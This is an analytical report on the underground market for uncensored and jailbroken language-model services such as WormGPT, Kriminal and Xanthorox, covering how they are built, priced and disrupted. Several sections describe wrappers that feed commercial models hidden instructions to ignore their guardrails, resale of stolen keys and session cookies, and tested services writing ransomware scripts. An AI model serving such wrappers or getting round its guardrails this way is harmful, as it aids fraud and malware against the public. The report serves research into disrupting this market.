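# Criminal services selling uncensored language models, and which interventions shrink the market

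## What is sold, who sells it and what shrinking the market means

A criminal model service sells access to a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for use in crime. Since 2023, sellers have advertised these services on crime forums and the messaging app Telegram. They target people who want things an ordinary chatbot refuses to write: malware, scam websites, or phishing emails, which trick the recipient into handing over money or passwords. Some of the services work, some are little more than copies of free products, and some are scams with no product. Police, payment companies and AI developers can act against the sellers, but researchers have measured the effect of very few such actions on this market, and much of the evidence comes from older criminal markets.

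### The WormGPT offer

WormGPT is the best-known example. Its developer, a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer, was selling it by July 2023 on HackForums, an English-language forum where hacking tools are widely traded, and later through a Telegram channel. He advertised it as an alternative to ChatGPT that would do "all sorts of illegal stuff". The journalist Brian Krebs, who interviewed him for Krebs on Security (2023), found licences on sale for €500 to €5,000. The developer said he had about 200 paying customers.

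WormGPT's buyers got a chat window much like ChatGPT's, with no length limit, a memory of the conversation and code formatting. The developer said it ran on GPT-J 6B, a small model from 2021 that anyone can download. He conceded to Krebs that a tester would see no difference between WormGPT and other uncensored AI, and attributed its advantage to a large body of extra data, which he kept secret. Buyers paid mostly for the convenience of not having to install a model, deal with refusals or hold an account with a company that watches for abuse.

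In an early test, Daniel Kelley, working with the email-security firm SlashNext, told WormGPT to write an email pressing an account manager to pay a fraudulent invoice. He described the result as persuasive and cunning in Security Boulevard's *WormGPT* (2023). He tested only one email and did not compare it with what an ordinary chatbot or a practised fraudster would have written. SlashNext also sells protection against such emails, and Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) warn in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* that security firms have clear incentives to present small experiments by criminals as a major phenomenon.

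Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Malla*, a study of 14 such services, paid for WormGPT and two rivals, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT, but never received access to any of them. WormGPT closed soon after Krebs's article, and its developer blamed press attention. According to Information Security Buzz, other sellers were using the WormGPT name by late 2024 for new chatbots that ran on stronger models.

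### Models, guardrails and wrappers

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting which word or fragment of a word is likely to come next. Its predictions depend on its weights, a file of numbers that the developer produces by training the model on a very large amount of text. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their main models private and let customers send requests over the internet. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it beyond the developer's control.

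Guardrails are the training, filters and account checks that make an AI service refuse or block harmful requests. Cisco Talos, Cisco's research arm, uses the word only for filters that act while the model is running, and calls the training "alignment". An uncensored model answers harmful requests because somebody removed its safeguards or nobody added any.

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) identified 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open-weight models, by tracing which models and training data each one was derived from. All 84 that the researchers checked by hand fitted the label. But the most popular model on their list, with over 19 million downloads, was a general-purpose model from the French company Mistral that had never had any moderation built in. Uncensored models are often simply ones whose developers never added moderation,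 and most people who download them do not intend to commit crimes.

An access key is a long string of characters that a program sends with each request so that the AI company knows which account to bill. Anyone who has the key can use the account, which is why thieves want it. Resold access means accounts or keys for mainstream AI services that the seller has stolen or bought in bulk.

A wrapper is a service that passes the buyer's requests to someone else's model under its own name and interface. *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (Todd, August 2026) describes one that offered criminals an unfiltered chatbot on five subscription tiers. The security firm ThreatDown found that the service's operators were reselling access to Grok, xAI's chatbot, which they had jailbroken, or tricked into ignoring its guardrails. The business ran on the open web, and Google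 indexed it.

### Crime by subscription

This business model is not new. Hughes and colleagues describe how hackers in the 1980s and early 1990s mostly built their own tools. Later, skilled people began selling tools to unskilled customers, who found them hard to use, and a side trade developed in helping them with configuration. Sellers then found they earned more by keeping the tool, running it themselves and charging for access with help included. Criminologists call this model cybercrime as a service.

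Crypters, for example, disguise malware so that antivirus programs miss it, but the disguise stops working as those programs catch up, so buyers keep paying. *Inside Crypter-as-a-Service* (2026), a study of the Russian-language forum Exploit, found that sellers there renewed the disguise continually, sometimes every day. At the cheap end, a Telegram bot charged per file. Sellers use forums to reach buyers and build a reputation, and chat channels to deliver the product, provide support and announce a new address when the old one disappears.

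When Lin and colleagues surveyed nine underground markets and forums for *Malla*, they found only 11 vendors selling language models in this way. The vendors had posted 25 adverts, 11 of them from a single vendor. Most had opened their forum accounts after February 2023 and seemed to use them for little else. WormGPT's developer was an exception, with an account dating from January 2021 and a record of selling password-stealing malware. New offers keep coming. In September 2026, *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* (Markovic, 2026) reported on Luciferus, a subscription service that the security firm Sophos had found on a hacking forum.

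The closest older comparable service is the booter, a website that sells denial-of-service attacks, which knock a target offline by flooding it with traffic. Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Booting the Booters*, put the usual price at $10 to $20 a month. The customers are often young and unskilled, and many of the sites are shopfronts. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, recorded large booters supplying attacks to other programs through automated connections, which lets smaller booters resell capacity much as a wrapper resells a model. Researchers turn to booters because police have repeatedly acted against them and because the attacks can be counted. The Cambridge Cybercrime Centre has records going back to 2014 from decoy machines, which log attacks when booters mistake them for useful relays.

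Ransomware affiliate programmes are a looser comparison. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. A core group writes the software and handles the extortion, while affiliates break into organisations, plant the software and share the ransom with the group. Affiliates must trust the group to pay them and protect their identities, so these programmes are a test of whether police can damage a criminal business by making its partners suspicious of one another. A chatbot subscriber has much less at stake, since he shares no proceeds with the seller and loses a month's fee if the seller cheats him.

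### Five measures of a market

A takedown is the seizure or disabling of a service's domains or servers. The number of sites removed is a poor guide to whether the market has shrunk. Five other measures are more useful, though each can mislead in its own way.

The number of active sellers is the easiest measure to get but also the easiest to get wrong, because adverts can stay up after the services they sell have stopped working. Lin and colleagues found that 24 of the 25 adverts in *Malla* were still up in March 2024, but by then only four of the nine services they had sampled still worked.

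Paying buyers are harder to count. The figure of 200 customers for WormGPT comes from its seller. A later chatbot using the WormGPT name had about 7,500 Telegram subscribers, but many of them may have been journalists and security researchers rather than customers.

Outsiders can sometimes see revenue because Bitcoin and similar currencies keep public ledgers. Lin and colleagues, for example, added up the payments into two addresses that WormGPT used. But revenue includes money taken by sellers who deliver nothing. When Cisco Talos tried to get access to FraudGPT, the seller supplied a login that failed, then asked for cryptocurrency in return for a way past the login page. A market made up entirely of such sellers could have high revenue without harming the public.

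The fourth measure is price for a given quality. If the better services close and the rest charge the same fee for a worse model, the price has gone up. Collier and colleagues describe the theory behind police crackdowns on drug markets, which is that greater risk for sellers should raise prices and higher prices should reduce consumption. They add that those markets have proved more resilient than the theory predicts. The Russian business daily Ведомости, in *В даркнете начали продавать нейросети под видом специального ИИ для взломов* (2026), reported in December that dark-web sellers were passing off ordinary models as special hacking AI, and quoted experts who said that buyers were overpaying. Buyers who realise this may stop using these services but continue to commit crimes.

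Harm to victims, meaning stolen money, infected machines and services knocked offline, is the reason the other four matter. Booters and chatbots also differ most here, because a flood of traffic can be logged, but nothing in a phishing email shows whether a chatbot wrote it or which one did.

An invented example shows how much the measures can differ. Ten services sell equally good models for $50 a month and have 1,000 customers in total. Two hundred of the customers are working fraudsters who each defraud five people a month, and the other 800 are dabblers who never defraud anyone. Police seize six of the services, which have 600 customers between them. Of those, 400 move to the four remaining services, which raise their price to $60. Another 100 download a free model and run it themselves. The last 100, all dabblers, give up.

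| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Active sellers | 10 | 4 |
| Paying buyers | 1,000 | 800 |
| Revenue per month | $50,000 | $48,000 |
| Price for the same quality | $50 | $60 |
| People defrauded per month | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Suppose a market serves 200 fraudsters and some dabblers. The number of sellers could fall by 60 per cent while every fraudster still had a tool. A warning could also scare off all the fraudsters and end the harm, even if the dabblers kept paying and no service closed.

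### Displacement, rebound and the missing comparison

Displacement is the movement of sellers or buyers to another service, place or method after an intervention. In the example, 500 of the 600 customers were displaced, 400 to another service and 100 to another method. Displacement to another place occurred after HackForums closed its section for booter advertisements in October 2016. A few months later somebody set up a new forum for these advertisements, and it had almost 800 members by the time it closed in 2018. Displacement is rarely complete. Collier and colleagues point out that a small booter can collapse under a sudden rush of customers from a larger one. Buyers who end up with a clumsier tool may also do less damage with it, so an intervention can succeed despite some displacement.

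Rebound is the return of activity towards its earlier level after an intervention. Displaced customers, sellers who reopen and newcomers who fill the gap can all cause it. Vu and colleagues found that after the booter seizures of December 2022, the replacement sites drew 80 to 90 per cent fewer visits than the originals, yet attack numbers recovered in about six weeks, so a study that stopped after a month would have missed the full recovery.

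Even a count taken over a long period has to be compared with what would have happened without the intervention, which can only be estimated. In the invented market, the number of victims stayed at 1,000. If fraud had been growing and the number would otherwise have reached 1,100, the seizures spared 100 people. If a seasonal lull would otherwise have reduced it to 900, the outcome was worse than it would have been without the seizures.

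In medicine a control group does this work. Police action against a worldwide market usually leaves no untouched group to serve as one, so Collier and colleagues used the market's own past. In simplified form, their model of weekly attacks is

$$\log \mu_t = \alpha + \beta t + \gamma_{m(t)} + \delta D_t$$

where $\mu_t$ is the expected number of attacks in week $t$, $\alpha$ sets the starting level, $\beta$ is the long-run trend, and $\gamma_{m(t)}$ is the usual effect of the month in which the week falls. $D_t$ is 1 in the weeks when the intervention is supposed to bite and 0 in all others. The effect is then $e^{\delta}-1$: if $\delta$ came out at −0.4, attacks ran about a third below expectation. The trend matters a good deal. In their data attacks were growing by roughly 1 per cent a week, so ten weeks of flat numbers would already amount to a fall of about a tenth.

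The method's main weakness is the choice of weeks for $D_t$. Collier and colleagues looked for periods when attacks dropped well below the model's predictions and then matched them to police actions and court cases, so anything else that happened in those weeks also affects the result. They acknowledge that unknown factors may have caused the drops. Christmas is a known confounder. The December 2022 seizures came just before it, and in two of the four attack datasets that Vu and colleagues used, attacks had also fallen significantly the Christmas before, when there was no takedown. Where an intervention reaches only one country, another country can provide a better baseline. Collier and colleagues compared attacks on Britain with attacks on the United States while British police were running warning adverts that only people in Britain could see.

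A baseline is harder to establish for criminal model services because they have a short history and few sellers, and because their suppliers can disrupt it unintentionally. On 4 January 2024 OpenAI retired two old models, and WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT, which ran on them, stopped working. If police had announced an operation against the sellers that week, a simple before-and-after count would have made it look as if the police had closed three services.

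## How the services are built and whom they depend on

WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT failed on the same day because none of their sellers owned a model. In most of the market, sellers still package language models built by other organisations. Some run a wrapper around a company's model, some sell the accounts or access keys themselves, and others download an open-weight model and run it on a server. A few say they have trained a model further on their own data. The method determines what a seller pays each month and which outside company can shut the service down.

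### What the 2023 services ran on

The earliest detailed evidence, from *Malla*, is now dated. Lin and colleagues collected 13,353 listings from the nine markets and forums, covering 30 November 2022 to 12 October 2023. They searched these with 145 keywords, filtered the results with GPT-4 and checked the rest by hand, which left adverts for 14 services. Sellers gave them two working copies free and sold them seven more. The seller of a service called DarkBERT grew suspicious of their questions and refused to deal.

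They also found 198 free public projects on Poe and FlowGPT, websites where anyone can set up a chatbot on top of an existing model. They picked out projects whose titles or descriptions looked malicious, sent each one harmful requests three times, and counted it if at least one of the three replies was usable. A chatbot that refused twice and complied once would pass, so the count is a poor measure of how well the projects worked.

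The researchers then had to find out which model each product used. WolfGPT and Evil-GPT came as program code that named the model. Poe and FlowGPT showed it on each project's page. For services with their own websites, the researchers recorded the traffic between the site and their browser, which sometimes revealed the model.

There were only hints about which models DarkGPT, EscapeGPT and FreedomGPT used. The researchers put the same 20 harmful requests to six candidate models, many times and under different settings, and used the 15,114 answers to train a program to recognise which model had written a given reply. In tests on answers of known origin, it scored 0.87 for both precision (how often it was right when it named a model) and recall (how many of that model's answers it caught). The program could only choose among the six candidates, so it would have misidentified a service running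 on any other model, but its results agreed with the hints.

Researchers identified eight models in all. Four were from OpenAI (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Davinci-002 and Davinci-003) and two from Anthropic (Claude-instant and Claude-2-100k). The other two, Pygmalion-13B and Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored, were open-weight. Of the 198 free projects, 174 used GPT-3.5.

The paid services relied just as heavily on OpenAI. The study names a model for seven of the 14, and six of those seven used OpenAI's. In 2023, OpenAI alone could have cut off most of the services whose models researchers could identify. Three of the six, the ones that failed together, did not need a jailbreak because they used the two Davinci models, which OpenAI had not trained to refuse in the way it trained GPT-3.5. Lin and colleagues class the Davinci models as uncensored, but customers could reach them only through OpenAI, which could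 cut off access.

### Wrappers

To run a wrapper, a seller needs an account with a model company, hidden instructions that get around the model's guardrails, a website and a way to take payment. The seller doesn't need powerful computers and pays the model company according to use. Scientific American's *Criminal AI is Here* reports that sellers learned from the first wave of these products that wrapping is cheap and easy and that a slick name attracts buyers.

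The best-documented case is Kriminal, the service on the open web that resells Grok. Its operators told buyers that it was "not a jailbreak wrapped around someone else's API" (an API lets one program use another). But ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* reports that the code the site sends to every visitor's browser listed its suppliers by name, each beside a link to the page where the operators top up their credit.

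Grok handled all the ordinary chats. OpenRouter, which passes requests to many models, supplied Mistral Large and Llama 3.3 for specialist tasks, and Tavily supplied web search. Google Cloud hosted the site behind Cloudflare, which shields websites and speeds them up, and NowPayments processed cryptocurrency payments. The site also listed Anthropic's Claude, but nothing in the code showed how the operators got access to it.

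ThreatDown argues that this patchwork of suppliers makes Kriminal hard to remove. Cloudflare handles the traffic without knowing its purpose, and NowPayments processes a payment without knowing what it bought, so an investigator has to send a separate complaint to each of about a dozen suppliers. The argument is sound for the hosting and payment companies but weaker for xAI, which receives the text of every request and whose model Kriminal mostly relied on. xAI also has grounds to act, because Grok's rules forbid both jailbreaking and reselling its output, according to SiliconANGLE's *Criminal AI tool Kriminal is mostly just Grok with a jailbreak* (2026). By 19 August, however, there was no public word of any action against the operators' accounts. Kriminal might still survive the loss of Grok, because its operators already had an OpenRouter account and could have sent the chats to a different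 model.

Other investigators have repeatedly found the same arrangement. The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* covers the security firm Cato Networks' work on two such tools. One, which appeared on BreachForums in February 2025, seemed to be a wrapper that gave Grok hidden instructions to ignore its guardrails. In *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, Ciancaglini and Sancho reviewed the market at the end of 2025 for Trend Micro's TrendAI research team. They found that selling jailbroken access to commercial models was still the dominant business, and they saw no home-grown models running on criminals' own machines.

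By June 2026 little had changed. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) describes the current products that use the WormGPT name as marketing shells that share no code with the original. Many are wrappers around Grok or Mistral's Mixtral. Rapid7 reports that FraudGPT has also moved towards wrapping jailbroken commercial models.

### Resold access

Someone reselling access needs a stock of accounts or keys, but no model or jailbreak and not much of a website. Sophos researchers saw one forum seller offering brokered keys for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, and another advertising cheap access to several models at once. Both were newcomers, yet their posts soon drew interest and endorsements from other accounts. These endorsements are weak evidence that the keys worked, since a seller can open several accounts and endorse his own posts.

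When the keys are stolen, the seller has almost no running costs. Rapid7 points out that the victim pays for the computing and the buyer escapes any restrictions attached to his own identity. The seller's main expense is replacing keys, which become worthless once the AI company cancels them or their owners notice the bill. Stolen business accounts can also be valuable for the customer data, source code or legal drafts that the owner's staff may have uploaded.

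Unlike the other three types, resold access leaves the model's guardrails on. A buyer using somebody else's ChatGPT account gets the same refusals as the owner did, unless he finds a jailbreak himself. He does get access to a strong model that is hard to trace to him, which is enough for many criminals. Rapid7 found that free tools and stolen access to ordinary AI services often remain the default at the cheap end of the market.

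A wrapper service can also run on stolen keys. Its operator then pays the model company nothing, and its customers may never learn that their requests pass through a victim's account.

### Hosted open-weight models

A seller who hosts an open-weight model downloads it for free and runs it on a rented server with graphics processors, the chips language models need to run quickly. No model company sees the requests or can cut off the seller's access. The rent is about the same whether customers send ten messages or ten thousand.

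The difference in costs helps to explain why small sellers prefer wrappers. If a model company charges $c$ per message and a server costs $F$ a month, hosting is cheaper only when the number of messages $n$ is large enough:

$$n > \frac{F}{c}$$

With invented prices of one cent a message for wrapping and $800 a month for a server, hosting would be cheaper only above 80,000 messages a month. A service with 200 customers who each send 100 messages a month would handle 20,000, so wrapping would cost it $200 a month and hosting $800.

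Nytheon AI, which its operators advertised on Telegram and the Russian forum XSS, was a hosted service with six tools. According to SC Media's *Dark web AI service abuses legitimate open-source models*, Cato Networks found that the service ran on several legitimate models and used a long hidden instruction to ignore content policies.

Some services are little more than an ordinary model with hidden instructions. Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026) reports that the security firm Positive Technologies and ITMO University's AI Talent Hub studied one service's leaked source code. The service ran on an open Mistral model that composed its answers from public articles on cybersecurity. Hidden instructions told the model to play an AI without limits. The seller had also advertised a tool that automatically scans for ways into a network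 and a generator of viruses that change their own code, but neither existed. About 200 of more than 4,000 registered users had paid. Experts quoted in Ведомости described models sold this way as both ordinary and safe, so some buyers may be paying for a model with the guardrails they wanted to avoid.

The supply of open-weight models is far larger than the criminal trade. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin and colleagues gathered 17,104 models from Hugging Face and classified 11,598 of them as uncensored. They found most of the models by searching for terms such as "uncensored", and others by searching for the names of well-known models. They labelled 1,218 models as uncensored and 1,218 as censored from their descriptions, then trained a program to infer the status of the rest from a graph of how all the models and their training data were related. The program was right about 99 per cent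 of the time on models whose status they already knew.

The 17,104 models in the census are not a random sample of the site, which had more than 700,000 by June 2024, so the census can't be used to conclude that two-thirds of open models are uncensored. Three-quarters of the 11,598 uncensored models are versions of other models on the list, compressed to run on cheaper computers.

Like the popular Mistral release, GPT-J, which WormGPT's developer said he had used, is a general-purpose model included in the count. Few of the makers' descriptions point to hacking. Of the 11,598, 413 mention offensive cybersecurity, 807 mention unrestricted coding, and 3,446 mention sexual or otherwise explicit role-play. Models labelled uncensored still refuse some requests. In a test of a sample on 55 harmful requests, the uncensored models' responses contained no refusal phrase 69 per cent of the time, compared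 with 23 per cent for the censored models.

ThreatDown used a narrower definition, counting only models whose makers label them "uncensored", "unfiltered" or something similar. SiliconANGLE reports that in July 2026 it counted 6,644 such models, with more than 22 million downloads in 30 days.

Very little of this supply shows up on crime forums. Lin and colleagues collected 16,106 listings from three forums by searching for the models' names, and found only 32 that actually concerned uncensored models. Twenty promoted applications. In the other 12, experienced users explained how to build a free substitute for paid services such as WormGPT. The search would have missed any seller who hid the model's name, as some operators do. Muah.AI, an erotic role-play service in the same study, had renamed its two open models so that users would not recognise them.

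Hugging Face can delete a model's page, but Lin and colleagues found that it relied on user reports to find models that broke its rules. They also found a third of the 11,598 models on at least one of five other hosting sites, most often OpenCSG and ModelScope. The company that rents a server to a hosted service therefore has the most direct power over that service, but it may not know what its customer is running.

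Some sellers remove even that dependence by selling software for the buyer to run. Trellix describes APEX AI, a hacking tool on the forum DarkForums, as software of this kind. A model company has no account to ban and no usage records to inspect, and existing buyers can keep using the software if the seller disappears. Trellix could not verify from outside whether APEX AI consistently did what the seller promised.

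### Sellers' own models

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on selected examples, so that it gets better at one kind of task or stops refusing requests. A seller needs a starting model, data, computing power and some skill. Building a model from nothing takes far more data, computing power and skill, and Ciancaglini and Sancho regard it as bad business for criminals, who can use models that legitimate companies have already spent billions developing. ReliaQuest's *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums* found that most forum users were trying to get malicious results from existing models, which is cheaper, faster and more reliable than making their own.

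Cost also limits legitimate hobbyists. Lin and colleagues looked at 562 uncensored models whose makers had disclosed their training methods on Hugging Face. The makers had trained 12 of these from scratch and fully retrained 27. They made the other 523 with cheaper techniques that adjust a small part of an existing model. A seller could therefore afford a light fine-tune, but there is little confirmed evidence that sellers do this.

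The account of how the original WormGPT, the most famous example, was built relies on its developer's claims. Other groups seek money before they have a product. Ciancaglini and Sancho found one using the WormGPT name to raise money for a "next-generation" model. It claimed to have raised more than $3 million from 147 investors, which the two researchers thought doubtful.

A seller who fine-tunes a model may still depend on the company that made it. Xanthorox's seller advertises it as running on private servers, but one account describes it as a fine-tuned version of Google's Gemini. If that account is right, Google could still switch it off.

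Ciancaglini and Sancho judged that no uncensored model available for download matched what Xanthorox was using, which was a good reason to stay with commercial models. A year later, according to Kommersant, the Russian researchers estimated that open-weight models performed about as well as closed ones on cybersecurity tasks. If so, sellers who lose access to a commercial model would now sacrifice less performance by switching to an open-weight one.

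### What sellers claim and what testers confirmed

Buyers cannot see which model a service uses, and sellers have good reason to hide it. A seller who admits to using Grok also reveals that xAI may be logging every request and could cut off the service at any time. Sellers therefore often claim to be independent of such companies, but these claims tend to prove false when checked.

In *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox*, Sancho, Ciancaglini and Gariuolo examined the service's output and the technology behind it. Ciancaglini and Sancho later wrote that the evidence strongly suggested Xanthorox sent requests by a disguised route to one or more mainstream models. The maker of KawaiiGPT, a free tool that appeared in July 2025, presents it as a custom-built model, but Ciancaglini and Sancho found that it relies on DeepSeek, Gemini and Kimi-K2.

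WormGPT 4, a successor to WormGPT, went on sale in September 2025. The origin of its underlying model is less clear, because its developers would neither confirm nor deny that they had trained their own. When Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested the service, it produced a working script to encrypt PDF files on a Windows computer and a ransom note with a 72-hour deadline.

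Unit 42 classes both WormGPT 4 and KawaiiGPT as purpose-built malicious models. Its tests do not show whether this is correct, because a jailbroken commercial model could have written the same script and note. The findings on KawaiiGPT contradict the classification, and Rapid7 counts "WormGPT v4" among the copycats.

The same caution applies to Luciferus, the subscription service from September 2026. Sophos' *Devil's advocate?* warns that such a service lowers the technical barrier to cybercrime, and Markovic reports that Sophos found that Luciferus could generate malware. That finding supports the seller's promise about what Luciferus will write, but it does not show whose model the service uses, even though the seller offers it as an alternative to jailbreaking ChatGPT or Claude.

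The best evidence of which model a service uses comes from its code or network traffic, which sellers seldom think to fake. Asking the chatbot is less reliable. Kriminal's replies named Grok, but ThreatDown treated them only as suggestive, since operators can make a chatbot give any answer. Adverts are the least reliable source and can mislead researchers too. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* lists EscapeGPT as running on GPT-J, citing the service's forum advert. But in *Malla*, the same research group had recorded EscapeGPT traffic that identified the model as GPT-3.5, and their program also chose GPT-3.5 from six candidates that included GPT-J.

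### Who can stop each type

Every seller needs somewhere to take orders, whatever the model. In 2023, Lin and colleagues found that WormGPT, FraudGPT and XXXGPT had shops on Sellix and BTCPay Server, which handle cryptocurrency payments, and that BLACKHATGPT had one on Netlify, an ordinary web host. Three of the four shops were still open in June 2024, including WormGPT's, although its seller had announced its closure in 2023. Two wrappers, BadGPT and EscapeGPT, were gone by then because the websites that ran them had shut down.

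The table shows what is particular to each type of supply and omits these shared dependencies. The last row covers software that buyers run themselves, which removes most outside control.

| Supply type | What the seller must obtain | Running cost | Who can cut it off | What limits them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrapper | An account with a model company and a way round its guardrails | A charge that rises with use | The model company, or a routing company such as OpenRouter | The seller can open a new account or switch to another model |
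| Resold access | Stolen or bulk-bought accounts and keys | Replacement stock; victims pay for the use of stolen keys | The AI company or the account's owner | Somebody must first notice the misuse |
| Hosted open-weight model | A free download and a server | Server rent, largely regardless of use | The server company | It may not know what the server is running, and the seller can move |
| Seller's own fine-tuned model | A starting model, data, computing power and skill | Training, then either server rent or a charge for use | The server company, or the model company if the starting model is commercial | As for a hosted model or a wrapper, depending on the starting model |
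| Software the buyer runs | A working package to sell | Almost nothing after the sale | Nobody, if the package includes its own model | Copies already sold keep working |

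## How the services are priced, advertised and kept in business

Most sellers pay a supplier monthly for a model or a server, and most charge their customers monthly too. Of the 14 services that Lin and colleagues found in 2023, eight charged a monthly subscription, two charged by the message, and four asked for a single payment.

### Prices since 2023

Lin and colleagues report prices of $5 to $199 a month. The $5 seems to come from CodeGPT and MakerGPT, one-off purchases that cost ten of HackForums' own tokens. The cheapest subscription was EscapeGPT at $64.98, and the most expensive was BLACKHATGPT at $199. Half of the eight services cost between $80 and $100. OpenAI was charging $20 a month for ChatGPT Plus at the time, so buyers paid several times the ordinary price. At least three of the eight services ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

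Outpost24's *Dark AI tools* lists two rival sellers of WormGPT with different prices. The one who announced it on HackForums asked €100 for a month and €550 for a year. The other, probably its developer, asked $90 for a month and $850 for a year.

Later services start at lower prices. WormGPT 4, which Unit 42 found on sale from about 27 September 2025, cost $50 a month. Trellix's *Weaponized AI* (2026) describes MessiahGPT, whose paid plans began at $8 a month. The highest prices have changed less. Kriminal's most expensive tier cost $99, according to Todd, or about 10 cents a message, which is what FreedomGPT charged in 2023. A seller on the Exploit forum asked $100 a month for a hosted service called APEX-AI and said this was an introductory price. Trellix thinks it is probably the successor to the APEX AI software that buyers ran themselves. If so, the seller has moved from selling a tool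 to renting one out.

Luciferus's forum advert listed three tiers at $35, $55 and $75, while its own website listed three tiers under different names at $22, $34.75 and $47.14 (Markovic, 2026, *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum*). Sophos noted the difference but did not explain it. Each website price is about 37 per cent lower than its forum counterpart, so the two lists probably describe the same three products, with a discount or currency conversion accounting for the difference.

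| Service | On sale | Price per month | Other terms | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLACKHATGPT | 2023 | $199 | None listed | Lin and colleagues |
| FraudGPT | 2023 | $90 | $200 for three months, $700 for a year | Outpost24 |
| WormGPT | 2023 | €100 | €550 for a year, €5,000 for a private installation | Outpost24 |
| WormGPT 4 | 2025 | $50 | $110 for three months, $175 for a year, $220 for life | Unit 42 |
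| Kriminal | 2026 | Up to $99 | Free tier | Todd |
| MessiahGPT | 2026 | From $8 | 50 free queries | Trellix |
| APEX-AI | 2026 | $100 | Introductory price | Trellix |
| Luciferus | 2026 | $35 to $75 on the forum, $22 to $47.14 on its site | Private model at a negotiated price | Markovic |

The table lists only a few adverts that researchers happened to notice, and the tiers allow different numbers of messages, so it can't give an average price. Services sold under the WormGPT name are slightly easier to compare. Over two years, a monthly subscription fell from about $110 to $50 and a yearly one from about $605 to $175. The sellers were different, but the models available to them had improved a great deal, so the price for a given quality probably fell even more.

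Buyers could not use price as a guide to quality. In an earlier version of *Malla*, Lin and colleagues measured how often each service produced malicious code that compiled and got past antivirus scanners. The rate was 52 per cent for Evil-GPT, which sold for $10, and 5 per cent for XXXGPT, which cost $90 a month.

Sellers also undercut one another openly. EscapeGPT's seller advertised a much lower price than WormGPT's and better performance. Lin and colleagues add that the services were cheap compared with ordinary malware, citing the Charybdis worm, which sold for $399, twice the price of BLACKHATGPT. That comparison makes the chatbots look like better value than they are, because the worm's buyer gets finished malware, while the subscriber gets a month of access to a tool that might help him write some.

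Discounts are steeper in the resale trade. Trellix found a service offering access to mainstream models at 65 per cent below the official price. A reseller paying full price could not sustain that discount for long, but stolen access would explain it. On Exploit, one trader runs a bot that buys session cookies, the small files that keep a browser logged in, for accounts with Anthropic's Claude. He pays $2 for a Pro account with at least half its allowance left, 50 cents for one nearly used up, and $35 for the largest plan.

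Free alternatives limit what anyone can charge for a basic chatbot. Lin and colleagues found forum users teaching others to build a substitute for WormGPT, and tools such as KawaiiGPT are free. WormGPT's seller wrote in his farewell message, which Outpost24 quotes, that anyone could get similar results from the public model he had used or from a jailbroken ChatGPT.

### Subscriptions, lifetime licences and free trials

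Lin and colleagues suggest that sellers prefer subscriptions because a low monthly fee attracts more customers than the price of a complete model and keeps them loyal. A subscription also limits what a buyer can lose if the seller disappears. The buyer of a lifetime licence risks the full price, because the seller is paid upfront and earns nothing more from that buyer by keeping the service running.

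The price of a lifetime licence gives a rough idea of how long anyone expects a service to last. Let $p$ be the monthly fee, $L$ the lifetime price and $q$ the chance, each month, that the service closes or the buyer loses interest. A buyer who pays monthly will hand over $p/q$ on average before he stops. The lifetime licence is the better deal only if

$$L < \frac{p}{q}, \quad \text{that is,} \quad q < \frac{p}{L}$$

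For WormGPT 4, $p/L$ is 50/220, or about 23 per cent, so the lifetime deal is better for a buyer unless he thinks there is more than a 23 per cent chance each month that he will stop using the service. DarkBERT, a 2023 service from FraudGPT's seller, cost $110 a month or $1,250 for life. Its lifetime deal was worthwhile only if that monthly chance was below about 9 per cent, so buyers had to be much more confident that they would keep using it.

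Buyers in 2023 were better off paying monthly. Outpost24 found that none of the tools from the WormGPT and FraudGPT sellers worked for more than a month and a half, although forum posts suggested that some customers had bought yearly or lifetime licences. A customer who paid €550 for a year of WormGPT could have had the same use of it for two monthly payments at most, €200 in total. FraudGPT's seller began deleting his adverts on 3 August 2023, about a week after he first offered DarkBERT.

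Free trials are now common. MessiahGPT gave visitors 50 queries without registration, Kriminal had a free tier, WormGPT 4's website had a button for a free trial, and a Telegram service called DarkGPT allowed three free questions. Trials cost sellers little. If a message costs the seller one cent, 50 free queries cost 50 cents, and he can stop once the visitor is convinced. A trial shows that a model responds, which is useful in a market where some products do not exist, but visitors cannot tell from it whose model is answering or whether the service will still be there next month.

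### What WormGPT earned

WormGPT is the only service in this market whose income researchers have traced in public records. Lin and colleagues found one Bitcoin address and one Ethereum address that its sellers used. Between 20 July and 12 September 2023 the addresses received 84 payments, which the researchers valued at $28,325, or $15,965 a month.

The Bitcoin address received 27 payments worth $26,783, an average of $992, while the Ether address received 57 payments worth $1,542, an average of $27. Neither average matches a listed price. At that summer's exchange rates, a month cost about $110, a year about $605 and a private installation about $5,500.

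An average can hide a mixture, so the Bitcoin payments can be split into $p$ private installations, $y$ yearly licences and $m$ monthly ones:

$$5{,}500p + 605y + 110m = 26{,}783, \qquad p + y + m = 27$$

The 27 sales could not have produced the Bitcoin total without private installations, because 27 yearly licences come to only $16,335. Two installations and 25 yearly licences still fall slightly short, and five installations exceed the total, so there must have been three or four. With three, there would have been about 15 yearly licences and nine monthly ones. With four, there would have been four or five yearly licences and the rest monthly. Those three or four customers would have supplied between 60 and 80 per cent of the Bitcoin income. Even at the second seller's higher yearly price of $850, 27 licences come to $22,950, which is still too little without a large buyer.

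No mixture of licences explains the Ether payments. Fourteen monthly licences would account for the whole $1,542, leaving nothing for the other 43 payments. Discounts, part payments or test transfers might explain some of the payments, but hardly most.

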